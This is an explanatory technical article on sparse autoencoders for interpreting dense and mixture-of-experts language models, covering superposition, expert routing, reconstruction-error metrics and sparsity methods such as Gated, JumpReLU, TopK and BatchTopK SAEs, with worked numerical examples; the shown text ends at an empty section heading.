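# Training sparse autoencoders on dense and mixture-of-experts language models

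## Superposition, expert layers and what a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to make that activity readable. At any point in its computation, a language model holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). People can rarely interpret these numbers individually. An SAE re-expresses the vector as a short list of active entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one recognisable property of the text, such as "this is French" or "a bracket is still open". SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

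Researchers developed much of the sparse autoencoder technique on dense transformers, in which every token uses all the parameters of every feed-forward layer. Many of the largest current models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which split those layers into many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Both kinds of model carry information from layer to layer in the same way.

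### The residual stream

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. Neither layer replaces the vector it receives: each computes an update and adds it on. If r is the vector for one token as it enters a block, then the block, as Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, write it (leaving out the normalisation steps), is two additions:

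u = r + Attn(r, earlier tokens)

r_next = u + FFN(u)

This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Later layers get information from earlier ones only through this sum. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 layers have added the results of about 100 neurons per dimension of the stream.

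Although each layer adds its output to the residual stream, adding a vector v at layer 10 does not simply shift the stream at layer 20 by v, because every layer in between responds non-linearly to the change. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, uses this point to argue against justifying interpretability methods by the architecture alone. Replacing a stream vector with an SAE's approximate copy is a change of this kind, so one has to measure how much damage it does downstream.

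### Superposition

The usual argument against reading the stream one coordinate at a time starts from the idea that a model represents each feature, meaning a property of the input, as a direction in the vector space. The vector for a token is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the model stores more than d features by using directions that overlap slightly.

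Three features in two dimensions make the smallest useful case. Space their directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the vector is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, which leaves the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Both features come out at half their true strength because each lowers the other's dot product, an effect called interference. If all three features are present at strength 1, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, so none of the features can be detected.

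Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features is present on half of all tokens, independently, then half of all tokens have two or more at once. If each is present on one token in a hundred, two or more coincide on only about 3 tokens in 10,000, so the model can represent the third feature with almost no interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Spaces with more dimensions have room for many more features, because the number of directions that are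 *almost* at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension.

In the three-feature example, every feature changes the first coordinate, so that coordinate alone doesn't show which features are active. A value of 0.5 could mean feature 1 at half strength, or features 1 and 2 both at full strength. If that coordinate is a neuron, the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things and no single label fits it.

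Superposition is the standard motivation for SAEs, and a plausible one, but an SAE that finds interpretable features is weak evidence for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that dictionary methods such as SAEs can find such features even where there is no superposition. It also points out that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves establish superposition, since a model with enough room for its features could still place them at an angle to its neurons. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors were unsure how much of their toy result carries over to real networks.

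### Dense layers and expert layers

In a dense model the feed-forward layer is one function, the same for every token. An MoE layer holds E separate functions of the same general form, the experts, plus a small router that picks m of them for each token. (Most papers write k for this number; m keeps it apart from the k of sparse autoencoders.) Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, give the standard version. If x is the vector entering the layer, the router multiplies it by a learned matrix with one row per expert:

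h = W_r x

Each of the E scores in h is thus a dot product between the token's vector and one expert's row. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer then runs the m experts with the highest weights, skips the others, and adds up the results:

y = Σ g_i E_i(x), summed over the m selected experts

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i is its weight. The sum y is added to the residual stream, just as a dense layer's output would be.

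If a layer has four experts, m = 2, and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the softmax weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer runs experts 1 and 2 and returns 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x). Some designs rescale the chosen weights to sum to one, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. DeepSeek's V3 model (2024) instead passes each score through a sigmoid function before rescaling, which gives 0.55 and 0.45. All three methods choose the same experts but send different vectors to the stream.

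The design is appealing because it saves computation. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Figures collected by Li (2026) in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* show that designers have moved over time towards more experts and a smaller fraction of them in use. This fraction, m/E, is the routing sparsity, and a smaller value means sparser routing.

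| Model | Routed experts per layer (E) | Experts per token (m) | m/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 128 | 8 | 0.063 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 0.031 |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 0.021 |

The shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's scores, also matters for interpretation. Dai and colleagues added shared experts to their design because tokens sent to different experts often need the same knowledge, which several experts would otherwise each have to learn. Some models, such as Qwen3-235B, have no shared experts.

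The second is load balancing. A router trained only to help prediction tends to collapse onto a few favourites, and the experts it passes over get too little training to become useful. The usual remedy is an extra term in the training loss:

L_bal = α Σ f_i P_i, summed over all routed experts

P_i is the average weight the router gives expert i, and f_i is the share of token assignments that go to expert i, scaled so that an even split gives 1. With even traffic, the sum equals 1. If every token went to the same m experts, with nearly all the weight on them, the sum would approach E/m, which is 16 for a layer with 128 experts and m = 8. The constant α sets how much this sum counts against prediction quality, and too large a value makes the model worse. DeepSeek-V3 therefore relies mainly on a bias for each expert, which training lowers when the expert is overloaded and raises when it is underused.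 The router uses the bias to rank the experts but leaves it out of the weights g_i. V3 also keeps a very small balancing loss as a backstop. With either method, the choice of experts for a token depends partly on load balancing, not just on the token's content.

### What the autoencoder computes

In the three-feature example, plain dot products misread the vector (0.5, 0.87). Someone who knew the three directions, and knew that at most two features are ever present, could read it correctly, because only features 1 and 2, each at strength 1, can produce it under that rule. Sparsity makes recovery possible even though there are more features than dimensions. An SAE tries to exploit sparsity without knowing the directions in advance, so it has to learn them from a large sample of activation vectors.

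The network has one hidden layer. Its n hidden units are the latents, and n, the dictionary size, is normally much larger than d, the length of the vector x. In the form that Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, use, the encoder computes how active each latent is and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The b terms are learned offsets. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, for instance by keeping only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes other versions that use a plain ReLU for σ and add a penalty on the size of z. Without a constraint of this kind, a dictionary this large could copy its input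 without separating it into parts.

A toy SAE with four latents shows the steps. Its offsets are zero, and its encoder and decoder use the same directions. After training, latents 1 to 3 point along f₁, f₂ and f₃. Latent 4 points along (0.5, 0.87), midway between f₁ and f₂, which could happen if those two features often occur together. A token has feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 0.8, so its vector is x = (0.6, 0.69).

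The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets 0.6, 0.3, −0.9 and 0.9. With k = 1, the activation function keeps the largest value and zeroes the others, so z = (0, 0, 0, 0.9). The decoder multiplies latent 4's direction by 0.9 and returns x̂ = (0.45, 0.78). The squared error is 0.03, and the squared length of x is 0.84.

The reconstruction is decent, but it is misleading as a reading of the token because the SAE shows one active feature where there were two. Latents 1 and 2 at strengths 1 and 0.8 would have rebuilt x exactly, but the budget allowed only one active latent. The squared error does not favour the description that matches the underlying features. In the toy case we can check the result against a list of the true features, but nobody has such a list for a real language model.

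It therefore helps to distinguish neurons, latents and features, which the literature often conflates. A neuron is a hidden unit in one of the language model's feed-forward layers or, in an MoE model, in a single expert, where it is computed only for tokens routed to that expert. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no special reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. A latent is part of the SAE, which is built after the model. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and a latent is at best a candidate for one. The definition of a feature is itself unsettled. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively chose properties to which a sufficiently large network would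 reliably dedicate a neuron. Many papers call SAE latents "features", which assumes a correspondence that they need to demonstrate.

### The same recipe for both architectures

The experts in an MoE model all share one residual stream, so the model has one vector of d numbers per token at each depth, as a dense model does. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compare the two architectures in *The Expert Strikes Back* and write a single update rule for both, in which the feed-forward term comes from either a dense layer or an MoE layer. An SAE needs only these vectors, so the equations above apply to an MoE model unchanged, and Lasy and colleagues used them that way on gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B.

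In a dense model, the same function computes a layer's feed-forward contribution to the summed vector for every token. In an MoE model, that contribution comes from the m experts the router selects at that layer, and two adjacent tokens may have no routed experts in common. Dai and colleagues count 120 ways to choose 2 experts from 16, and 4,426,165,368 ways to choose 8 from 64. Both models use the same amount of computation if each of the 64 experts is a quarter of the size. The SAE receives only the sum, without a record of which experts contributed to it.

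Most work with SAEs has been on dense models. The timeline of SAE work in the survey by Shu and colleagues covers GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which are all dense, and GPT-4 and Claude 3, whose developers have not disclosed the architecture. Open models have meanwhile moved towards MoE. Herbst and colleagues call MoE the dominant choice for scaling language models, and every model in the table above has openly available weights. Wiggers (2026) reports in *Introducing Olmo-core 3* that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), whose Olmo models are widely used in open research, has rebuilt its training software around large MoE models for the next Olmo generation.

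## Reconstruction error and how it is measured

The toy SAE in the previous section lost less than 4% of its vector's squared length (0.03 out of 0.84) but still misidentified which features were active. Researchers report reconstruction error anyway because it is easy to compute and doesn't require a list of the true features. They measure it in several ways, and the same SAE can look excellent on one measure and poor on another.

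### Error in the activations

The quantity that training reduces is the mean squared error, the average over N tokens of the squared distance between each vector and its reconstruction:

MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖x_i − x̂_i‖²

Its size depends on the scale of the activations. If every vector doubles in length, the MSE quadruples, so an MSE on its own says little about how good an SAE is. The usual remedy is to divide by the variance, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained:

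FVU = Σ ‖x_i − x̂_i‖² / Σ ‖x_i − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation vector. A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0. One that always returned x̄ would have an FVU of 1, and a bad SAE can have an FVU above 1. Explained variance is 1 − FVU. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) call this ratio normalised MSE in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, but they first subtract from each vector the mean of its own coordinates and scale the result to length 1.

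Other papers normalise the error differently. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) divides each token's squared error by the squared length of that token's vector, ‖x‖², and then averages the results. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) divides the length of the error by the length of the vector without squaring either, so its 0.34 corresponds to roughly 0.12 on a squared scale.

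Reconstruction error can be a much larger fraction of the activations' variance than of their average squared length. The average squared length equals the variance plus ‖x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean activation. Suppose an offset common to all tokens makes up 90% of the average squared length, and the variance makes up the other 10%. An SAE can store this offset in its bias without using any latents. If its remaining error is 5% of the average squared length, that error is 50% of the variance.

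None of these ratios measures how the SAE produces its reconstruction. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every possible vector perfectly by giving each one its own latent, though the result would be uninformative.

### A few very large tokens

A few very large activations can also dominate an average over squared quantities. Suppose the mean activation is zero, and one token in 100 has an activation of norm (length) 1,000 while the other 99 have a norm of 30. The large token contributes 1,000,000 to the total squared length, and the other 99 together contribute 89,100. An SAE that reconstructs the large vector exactly and returns zero for the other 99 has an FVU of 89,100 / 1,089,100, or about 0.08, so it explains 92% of the variance despite being useless on 99 of the 100 tokens. The table compares it with an SAE that has the opposite fault.

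| Measure | Rebuilds only the large vector | Rebuilds all but the large vector |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 891 | 10,000 |
| FVU | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Average of error / ‖x‖² per token | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| FVU with the large token removed | 1 | 0 |

Real models do produce such vectors. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's report on the SAEs it trained for its own dense and MoE models, describes filtering out activations with extremely large norms to keep training stable. These activations appeared most often in the dense models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of an input. Because the training loss is a squared error, a few first tokens could determine much of what the SAE learns if they were not filtered out. But the SAE does not learn to reconstruct the vectors that are filtered out, so anyone who later runs the language model on reconstructions has to decide what to do at the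 first position, and should report the choice.

Zaher and colleagues found a few unusually long vectors at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. To keep these from dominating the results, they used trimmed means, which discard the extreme values at both ends before averaging. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, kept only tokens after position 200 in each text, because earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens, so their error figures and those of Engels and colleagues cover no token positions in common.

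### Damage to the model's predictions

A more direct test is to put the reconstruction to work. The experimenter runs the language model up to the chosen layer, replaces x with x̂, lets the remaining layers run, and measures the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The simplest figure is the rise in loss, CE_recon − CE_clean. Many papers instead report loss recovered, which places the result on a scale between the intact model and one whose vector at that layer is all zeros:

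loss recovered = (CE_zero − CE_recon) / (CE_zero − CE_clean)

A score of 1 means the reconstruction does no damage, 0 means it is no better than zeros, and a negative score means it is worse than zeros.

Setting activations to zero gives such a poor baseline that a reconstruction can score highly even when it raises the loss substantially. Mendoza-Smith reports a score of 0.947 for an SAE with 4,096 latents and k = 64 at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small dense model. The clean loss there is 3.44 and the zeroed loss is 12.73. A uniform guess over the model's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 10.8, so the zeroed model does worse than guessing. The score implies that the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.49, which means that the probability of the correct next token typically falls by a factor of 1.6.

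The baseline also varies between layers. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, the clean loss is 2.29 and the zeroed loss is 23.30. An SAE with 816 latents scores 0.946 there, nearly the same as the one on Pythia, but it raises the loss by 1.13.

Gao and colleagues make this objection to loss recovered and propose a compute-equivalent measure. They ask how much training compute C′ a language model would need in order to reach the loss of the model with reconstructions spliced in, and report it as a fraction of the compute C that the original model took:

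L(C′) = CE_recon, compute-equivalent = C′ / C

The largest SAE in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" has 16 million latents and was trained on the residual stream of GPT-4. It recovers 98.2% of the loss against the zero baseline. When its reconstructions replace the original activations, GPT-4's loss matches that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, based on the curve of loss against training compute for models of that family.

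The two numbers are compatible because loss falls very slowly with compute, C. In an invented example where loss is proportional to C^(−0.05) and the full model's loss is 2, a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.24. If zeroing the activations raises the full model's loss to 15.5, the increase of 0.24 is 1.8% of the gap between 2 and 15.5.

The compute-equivalent measure requires the curve L, which researchers outside the developing company seldom have. It is also still based on an average over tokens, as is every loss measure here, so improvements on some tokens can hide harm on others. Gao and colleagues therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole predicted distribution p of the intact model with the distribution q after splicing:

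KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Any change in the predictions makes this quantity positive, whether or not it happens to favour the correct token.

### Why low error and low damage come apart

Squared error counts every direction in the residual stream equally, and the later layers do not use every direction equally. Write e = x − x̂ for the error vector. For small errors,

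KL ≈ ½ eᵀG e

where G is a matrix that describes how strongly the model's output responds to a change in each direction at x. Plain squared error is eᵀe, the same expression with G replaced by the identity matrix. Zaher and colleagues set out this geometry as the motivation for their work, though they do not compute G for any model.

For example, suppose that in two dimensions the output responds strongly to the first coordinate and hardly at all to the second, with G = diag(4, 0.01). An error of (0.5, 0) has a squared size of 0.25 and a KL of 0.5, while an error of (0, 3) has a squared size of 9 and a KL of 0.045. The second error's squared size is 36 times that of the first, but its KL is less than a tenth as large. In an MoE model, a small error may also change which experts the routers in later layers assign to a token.

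Mendoza-Smith's tables contain several measured cases, all with k = 64. The last column follows from his scores and baselines.

| Model and layer | SAE | Latents | Relative error | Loss recovered | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | standard | 4,096 | 0.342 | 0.947 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 5 | expander | 4,096 | 0.341 | 0.036 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | standard | 240 | 0.541 | 0.911 | 1.9 |
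| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | standard | 16,384 | 0.591 | 0.936 | 1.3 |

The Pythia pair is the more dramatic example, with equal relative error and ten times the damage, but its two SAEs differ in both type and layer. One is an expander SAE at layer 5, the last in the model. An expander SAE restricts each latent to a few coordinates of the stream, here 50 out of 512. Mendoza-Smith attributes the damage to the layer, because its output goes almost straight into the matrix that produces the token scores and the standard SAE does even worse there, with a score of −0.55. Among the expander SAEs at layer 5, the one with 7 coordinates per latent has a lower error than the one with 200 (0.375 against 0.433) but does more harm (a score of −0.347 against −0.163).

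The two Qwen SAEs give cleaner evidence because they share the same model, layer, data and k. The SAE with 16,384 latents reconstructs worse than the one with 240 but preserves the predictions better. Each was trained on only 200,000 tokens, whereas Gao and colleagues used 40 billion for GPT-4, and the wider SAE may have suffered more from the short training. Longer training might change the ranking, but the two measures disagree about these SAEs as trained.

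FVU still has some use as a guide to damage. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that MSE and the rise in loss follow a clean power law when only the dictionary size varies. The relation changes with the method. With 128 active latents, an SAE that keeps the k largest values does less damage than other designs at the same MSE.

Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors raise the loss more than random perturbations of the same length do. Engels and colleagues recount the follow-up work, in which the effect vanished when the comparison used perturbations along the difference between two real activations. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions probably has little effect on the model's output, so it is too weak a baseline.

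### The structure of the remainder

Engels and colleagues call the variance that SAEs fail to explain "dark matter", and they asked whether it has structure. They took about 247,000 activations from the Pile, a large text collection, and used 150,000 of them to fit a matrix B that predicts the error vector e from the activation x. On the rest, the prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in e, depending on the SAE, whereas it would have failed if the error were noise. A similar fit to the squared length of e explained 70% to 95% of its variance.

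A missing latent would produce a predictable error of this kind. If a feature has no latent, and its direction is at right angles to every other feature's direction, its entire contribution stays in the error, and that contribution is a projection of x. Reconstructions that are too short do not fully explain the predictable error. Those from Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind's released SAEs for Gemma 2) are about 10% shorter than the originals. If this were the only cause, the predicted error would point along x, but its cosine similarity with x is only about 0.5.

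Adding the predicted error back to the reconstruction leaves a remainder, which they measure as

FVU_nonlinear = FVU of (x̂ + Bx)

At the middle layers studied most closely, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, wider dictionaries at a fixed L0 reduce the total FVU only by reducing its linearly predictable part. The remainder stays roughly constant. At four other layers the remainder fell somewhat with width, although this is based on few SAEs. It also falls when more latents are active.

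The remainder of the error seems to differ somewhat in kind from the predictable part. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error left by an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60 at layer 20 of the 9B model. The SAE for the remainder had an FVU of 0.59, against 0.54 for the predictable part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Both parts raise the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the remainder is not harmless noise. A slower and more accurate method of choosing the active latents cut total FVU by 3 to 5% but barely reduced the remainder.

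*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the "nonlinear" part of the error is only what one fitted linear map (with an offset) fails to predict, so it need not consist purely of nonlinear structure. The predictable part also need not consist of interpretable features. The survey cautions that the figures for the error vector are averages over coordinates, not shares of the total error, so the common summary "about half of the error is linear" is rather imprecise.

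Researchers have proposed two explanations for why part of the error would remain as the dictionary gets wider. Gao and colleagues, whose scaling law fits better with a constant error term, suggested that activations may contain nearly unstructured noise. Zaher and colleagues propose curvature. If activations lie on a curved surface, a combination of a few fixed directions gives only a flat approximation, and its error grows with the curvature. They generated 150 artificial surfaces and trained SAEs with k = 32 on each. The SAEs reconstructed the exactly flat surfaces almost perfectly, and on the others curvature was the best predictor of the error left at the largest width. In Gemma 2, six layers, three per model, had SAEs of enough different widths to estimate an error floor. Within each model, the floor was higher where curvature and dimension were higher, as expected. Zaher and colleagues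 call this result suggestive and leave open whether the floor would remain at unlimited width.

Some of the error, however, arises because the dictionary uses its latents for other features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs leave a smaller error, and a linear map predicts less of it, as one would expect if they had found latents for medical features that the general ones lack. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives which features an optimal dictionary can omit. These include features that vary widely while the existing latents are off. But if the dictionary has a latent for "dog" and labradors never appear without dogs, it cannot omit "labrador"; the dog latent has to absorb the labrador direction, even if the two directions are orthogonal. So a feature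 can be absent from the error without having its own latent.

### When two FVU figures are comparable

Published error figures come with different conventions, and the difference between two conventions can easily exceed the difference between two SAEs.

| Source | Error relative to | Tokens and scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | variance | 64-token texts, every vector scaled to length 1 |
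| Engels and colleagues | variance | only tokens after position 200 |
| Zaher and colleagues | each token's squared length | trimmed mean over tokens |
| Mendoza-Smith | each token's length, not squared | every position in 128-token texts, unscaled |

Two FVU figures are comparable when they come from the same model, layer and text, with the same normalisation and the same rule for excluding tokens. The averaging method must also match, because in the example above the ratio of totals was 0.08 and the average of ratios was 0.99 for the same SAE. When comparing dictionaries, k should also be equal, since more active latents lower the error of almost any SAE.

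Zaher and colleagues measured error on web pages and on Wikipedia articles, and the two curves followed each other closely through the layers of Gemma 2. The choice of text can matter more when the text is unlike the training data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reports that SAEs trained on web text violate its conditions for an optimal dictionary when tested on code.

Comparing a dense model with an MoE model breaks the "same model" condition. Even with everything else matched, the FVU denominators are the variances of two different sets of activations, and one model may have a larger share of its variance in a few directions that any SAE would capture. An FVU of 0.2 on one model and 0.3 on the other would show that the first SAE left a smaller share of its own target's variance unexplained. Other evidence would be needed to conclude that the first model's features are fewer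 or cleaner.

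## Sparsity: penalties, fixed budgets and their side effects

Reconstruction error should be reported with a measure of sparsity. The usual measure is L0, the number of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens. For the toy SAE with four latents, the output z = (0, 0, 0, 0.9) has an L0 of 1.

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the obvious training objective, reconstruction error plus λ times L0, where the constant λ sets the penalty for each active latent. L0 stays the same if an activation falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and changes only when the activation reaches zero. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the optimiser towards fewer active latents. SAE designers instead penalise a quantity with a usable gradient, estimate the missing gradient, or fix the number of active latents in advance.

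### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The baseline that Gao and colleagues describe, a ReLU SAE of a kind common in 2023, penalises the sum of the activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

ReLU keeps every z_i at zero or above, so this sum equals the L1 norm of z. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder column leaves x̂ unchanged but halves the penalty, so training would shrink the activations without making the SAE any sparser. Designers prevent this by holding each decoder column at length 1, or by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column.

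One latent is enough to show the side effect. Let x now be a single number, the true strength of a feature, and let z be the activation that the SAE gives it. The loss is

(x − z)² + λz

Its derivative with respect to z is −2(x − z) + λ, which is zero at

z = x − λ/2

With x = 2 and λ = 0.4, the best activation is 1.8. The loss there is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76, compared with 0.8 at the accurate value of 2. For x below 0.2, the formula gives a negative number, which ReLU can't output, so the best activation is 0 and the latent stays off. The penalty is meant to switch off weak activations, but it also subtracts 0.2 from every activation that survives. This reduces a feature of strength 2 by a tenth and a feature of strength 0.4 by half. Researchers call this effect shrinkage.

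Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by freezing a trained SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents, then re-optimising only the activation sizes. The activations rose on average in ReLU SAEs, while those in SAEs trained without an L1 penalty changed less and with no bias in either direction.

A reconstruction x̂ shorter than the original x does not by itself prove shrinkage. If the error e is at right angles to x̂, then ‖x̂‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖e‖². When ‖e‖² is 19% of ‖x‖², x̂ is therefore 10% shorter than x, even with the best possible activations. This could explain the 10% shortfall in the Gemma Scope reconstructions.

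### Gates and thresholds

An activation carries two pieces of information: whether the latent is on, and how strongly. Only the on/off decision needs a penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore compute a gate and a magnitude for each latent:

gate_i = w_i · (x − b_pre) + b_gate,i

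mag_i = ReLU(s_i w_i · (x − b_pre) + b_mag,i)

z_i = mag_i if gate_i > 0, otherwise 0

The gate and the magnitude share the direction w_i and differ only in a learned scale s_i and their offsets. The L1 penalty, whose coefficient λ the user still has to choose, applies to the positive gate values and not to the magnitudes. Because the on/off step has no useful gradient, the loss also includes the error of a second reconstruction, which uses the gate values and a frozen copy of the decoder. This term trains the gates to turn on latents that help reconstruction. It raises the compute per training step by 50%, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs that had 50% more latents.

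The Gated SAEs showed no shrinkage, but this explained only a little of their advantage. In a one-layer language model, the same researchers froze the directions of a trained ReLU SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. That removed the shrinkage and slightly improved the loss recovered, but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. The L1 penalty therefore seems to worsen both the directions an SAE learns and its activations.

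Because the gate and the magnitude share a direction, a Gated SAE is equivalent to one with a threshold for each latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train the thresholds directly. If a_i is the encoder's output for latent i before any activation function, their JumpReLU rule is

z_i = a_i if a_i > θ_i, otherwise 0

A threshold helps because encoder outputs for absent features are often slightly positive, for instance because of interference. A ReLU SAE can remove these false activations by lowering the latent's offset, but that also shrinks the genuine ones. JumpReLU sets outputs below θ_i to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

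The loss is reconstruction error plus λ times L0 itself. In the one-latent example, keeping the latent adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds x², so the best cutoff is x = √λ. With λ = 0.04 the cutoff is 0.2, the same as under the L1 penalty, but a feature of strength 2 keeps an activation of 2.

The remaining difficulty is how to train θ_i. On any one token, a tiny change in the threshold almost never changes anything. Over many tokens, though, a small rise in θ_i turns the latent off on the few tokens where a_i was only just above it. Each of these tokens saves λ and adds some reconstruction error, so the average loss does have a slope:

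slope = (average added error at the threshold − λ) × density of a_i at θ_i

Gradient descent lowers the threshold where turning the latent on reduces reconstruction error by more than λ, and raises it where the reduction is less than λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from tokens whose a_i falls in a window of width ε = 0.001 around θ_i, for activations scaled to a mean square of 1. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier, and a wider one makes it more biased. Their method is a straight-through estimator, meaning that the SAE computes its output with the true step function, but the gradient calculation treats the step as a ramp inside the window.

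The user controls L0 only indirectly, through λ, so reaching a particular value usually takes several training runs. *Jumping Ahead* also gives a version of the penalty for training toward a chosen L0: λ(L0/L0_target − 1)².

### Fixed budgets

A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest encoder outputs on each token, so it needs no sparsity penalty. k fixes L0 exactly, and training only has to reduce the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues, who took the rule from a 2013 design by Makhzani and Frey, thought using the same k for every token was probably suboptimal.

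Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pool the budget over a batch of B tokens and keep the B × k largest activations. Suppose k = 2 and a batch has two tokens, with encoder outputs of 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 on "Canada" and 2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on "the". TopK keeps 5 and 4 on "Canada" and 2 and 0.3 on "the". BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 on "Canada" and only the 2 on "the". In one SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The marker at the start of each text, which carries little information, activated very few.

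During training, a token's active latents depend on which other tokens share its batch. Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence after training by replacing the ranking with a fixed threshold. The threshold is the smallest activation that survives in each batch (2 in the example), averaged over many batches. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with a single threshold for all latents.

Penalties and budgets are closely related. *Priors in Time* (2025) treats a budget as a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, which penalizes activity as λ does. TopK has a separate multiplier for each token, set so that k latents are active, while BatchTopK has one multiplier for the whole batch.

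| Method | Sparsity setting | Tested on | Result at equal L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | λ | a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | better than ReLU at every site; at many sites, half the L0 gave the same loss recovered |
| TopK | k | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | lower error than ReLU, by more in larger dictionaries; error close to Gated |
| JumpReLU | λ, with window width ε | Gemma 2 9B | as good as TopK or slightly better; better than Gated |
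| BatchTopK | average k | GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B | lower error than TopK; ahead of JumpReLU on GPT-2, mixed on Gemma |

Apart from the halved L0 for Gated SAEs, these results are gaps between plotted curves. Each method's most favourable comparison also comes from the paper that introduced it. The safest conclusion is that all four improve on ReLU with an L1 penalty. The differences among the four are smaller, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues themselves call JumpReLU a mild improvement.

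The language-model versions of all these designs date from 2024, and researchers still choose among them. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK for both dense and MoE models. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies how long features last across tokens, uses BatchTopK with a threshold at inference for every SAE. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) reintroduces penalties, applying them to the activations before the TopK step, though its experiments are on vision models.

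### Latents that never fire and latents that fire too often

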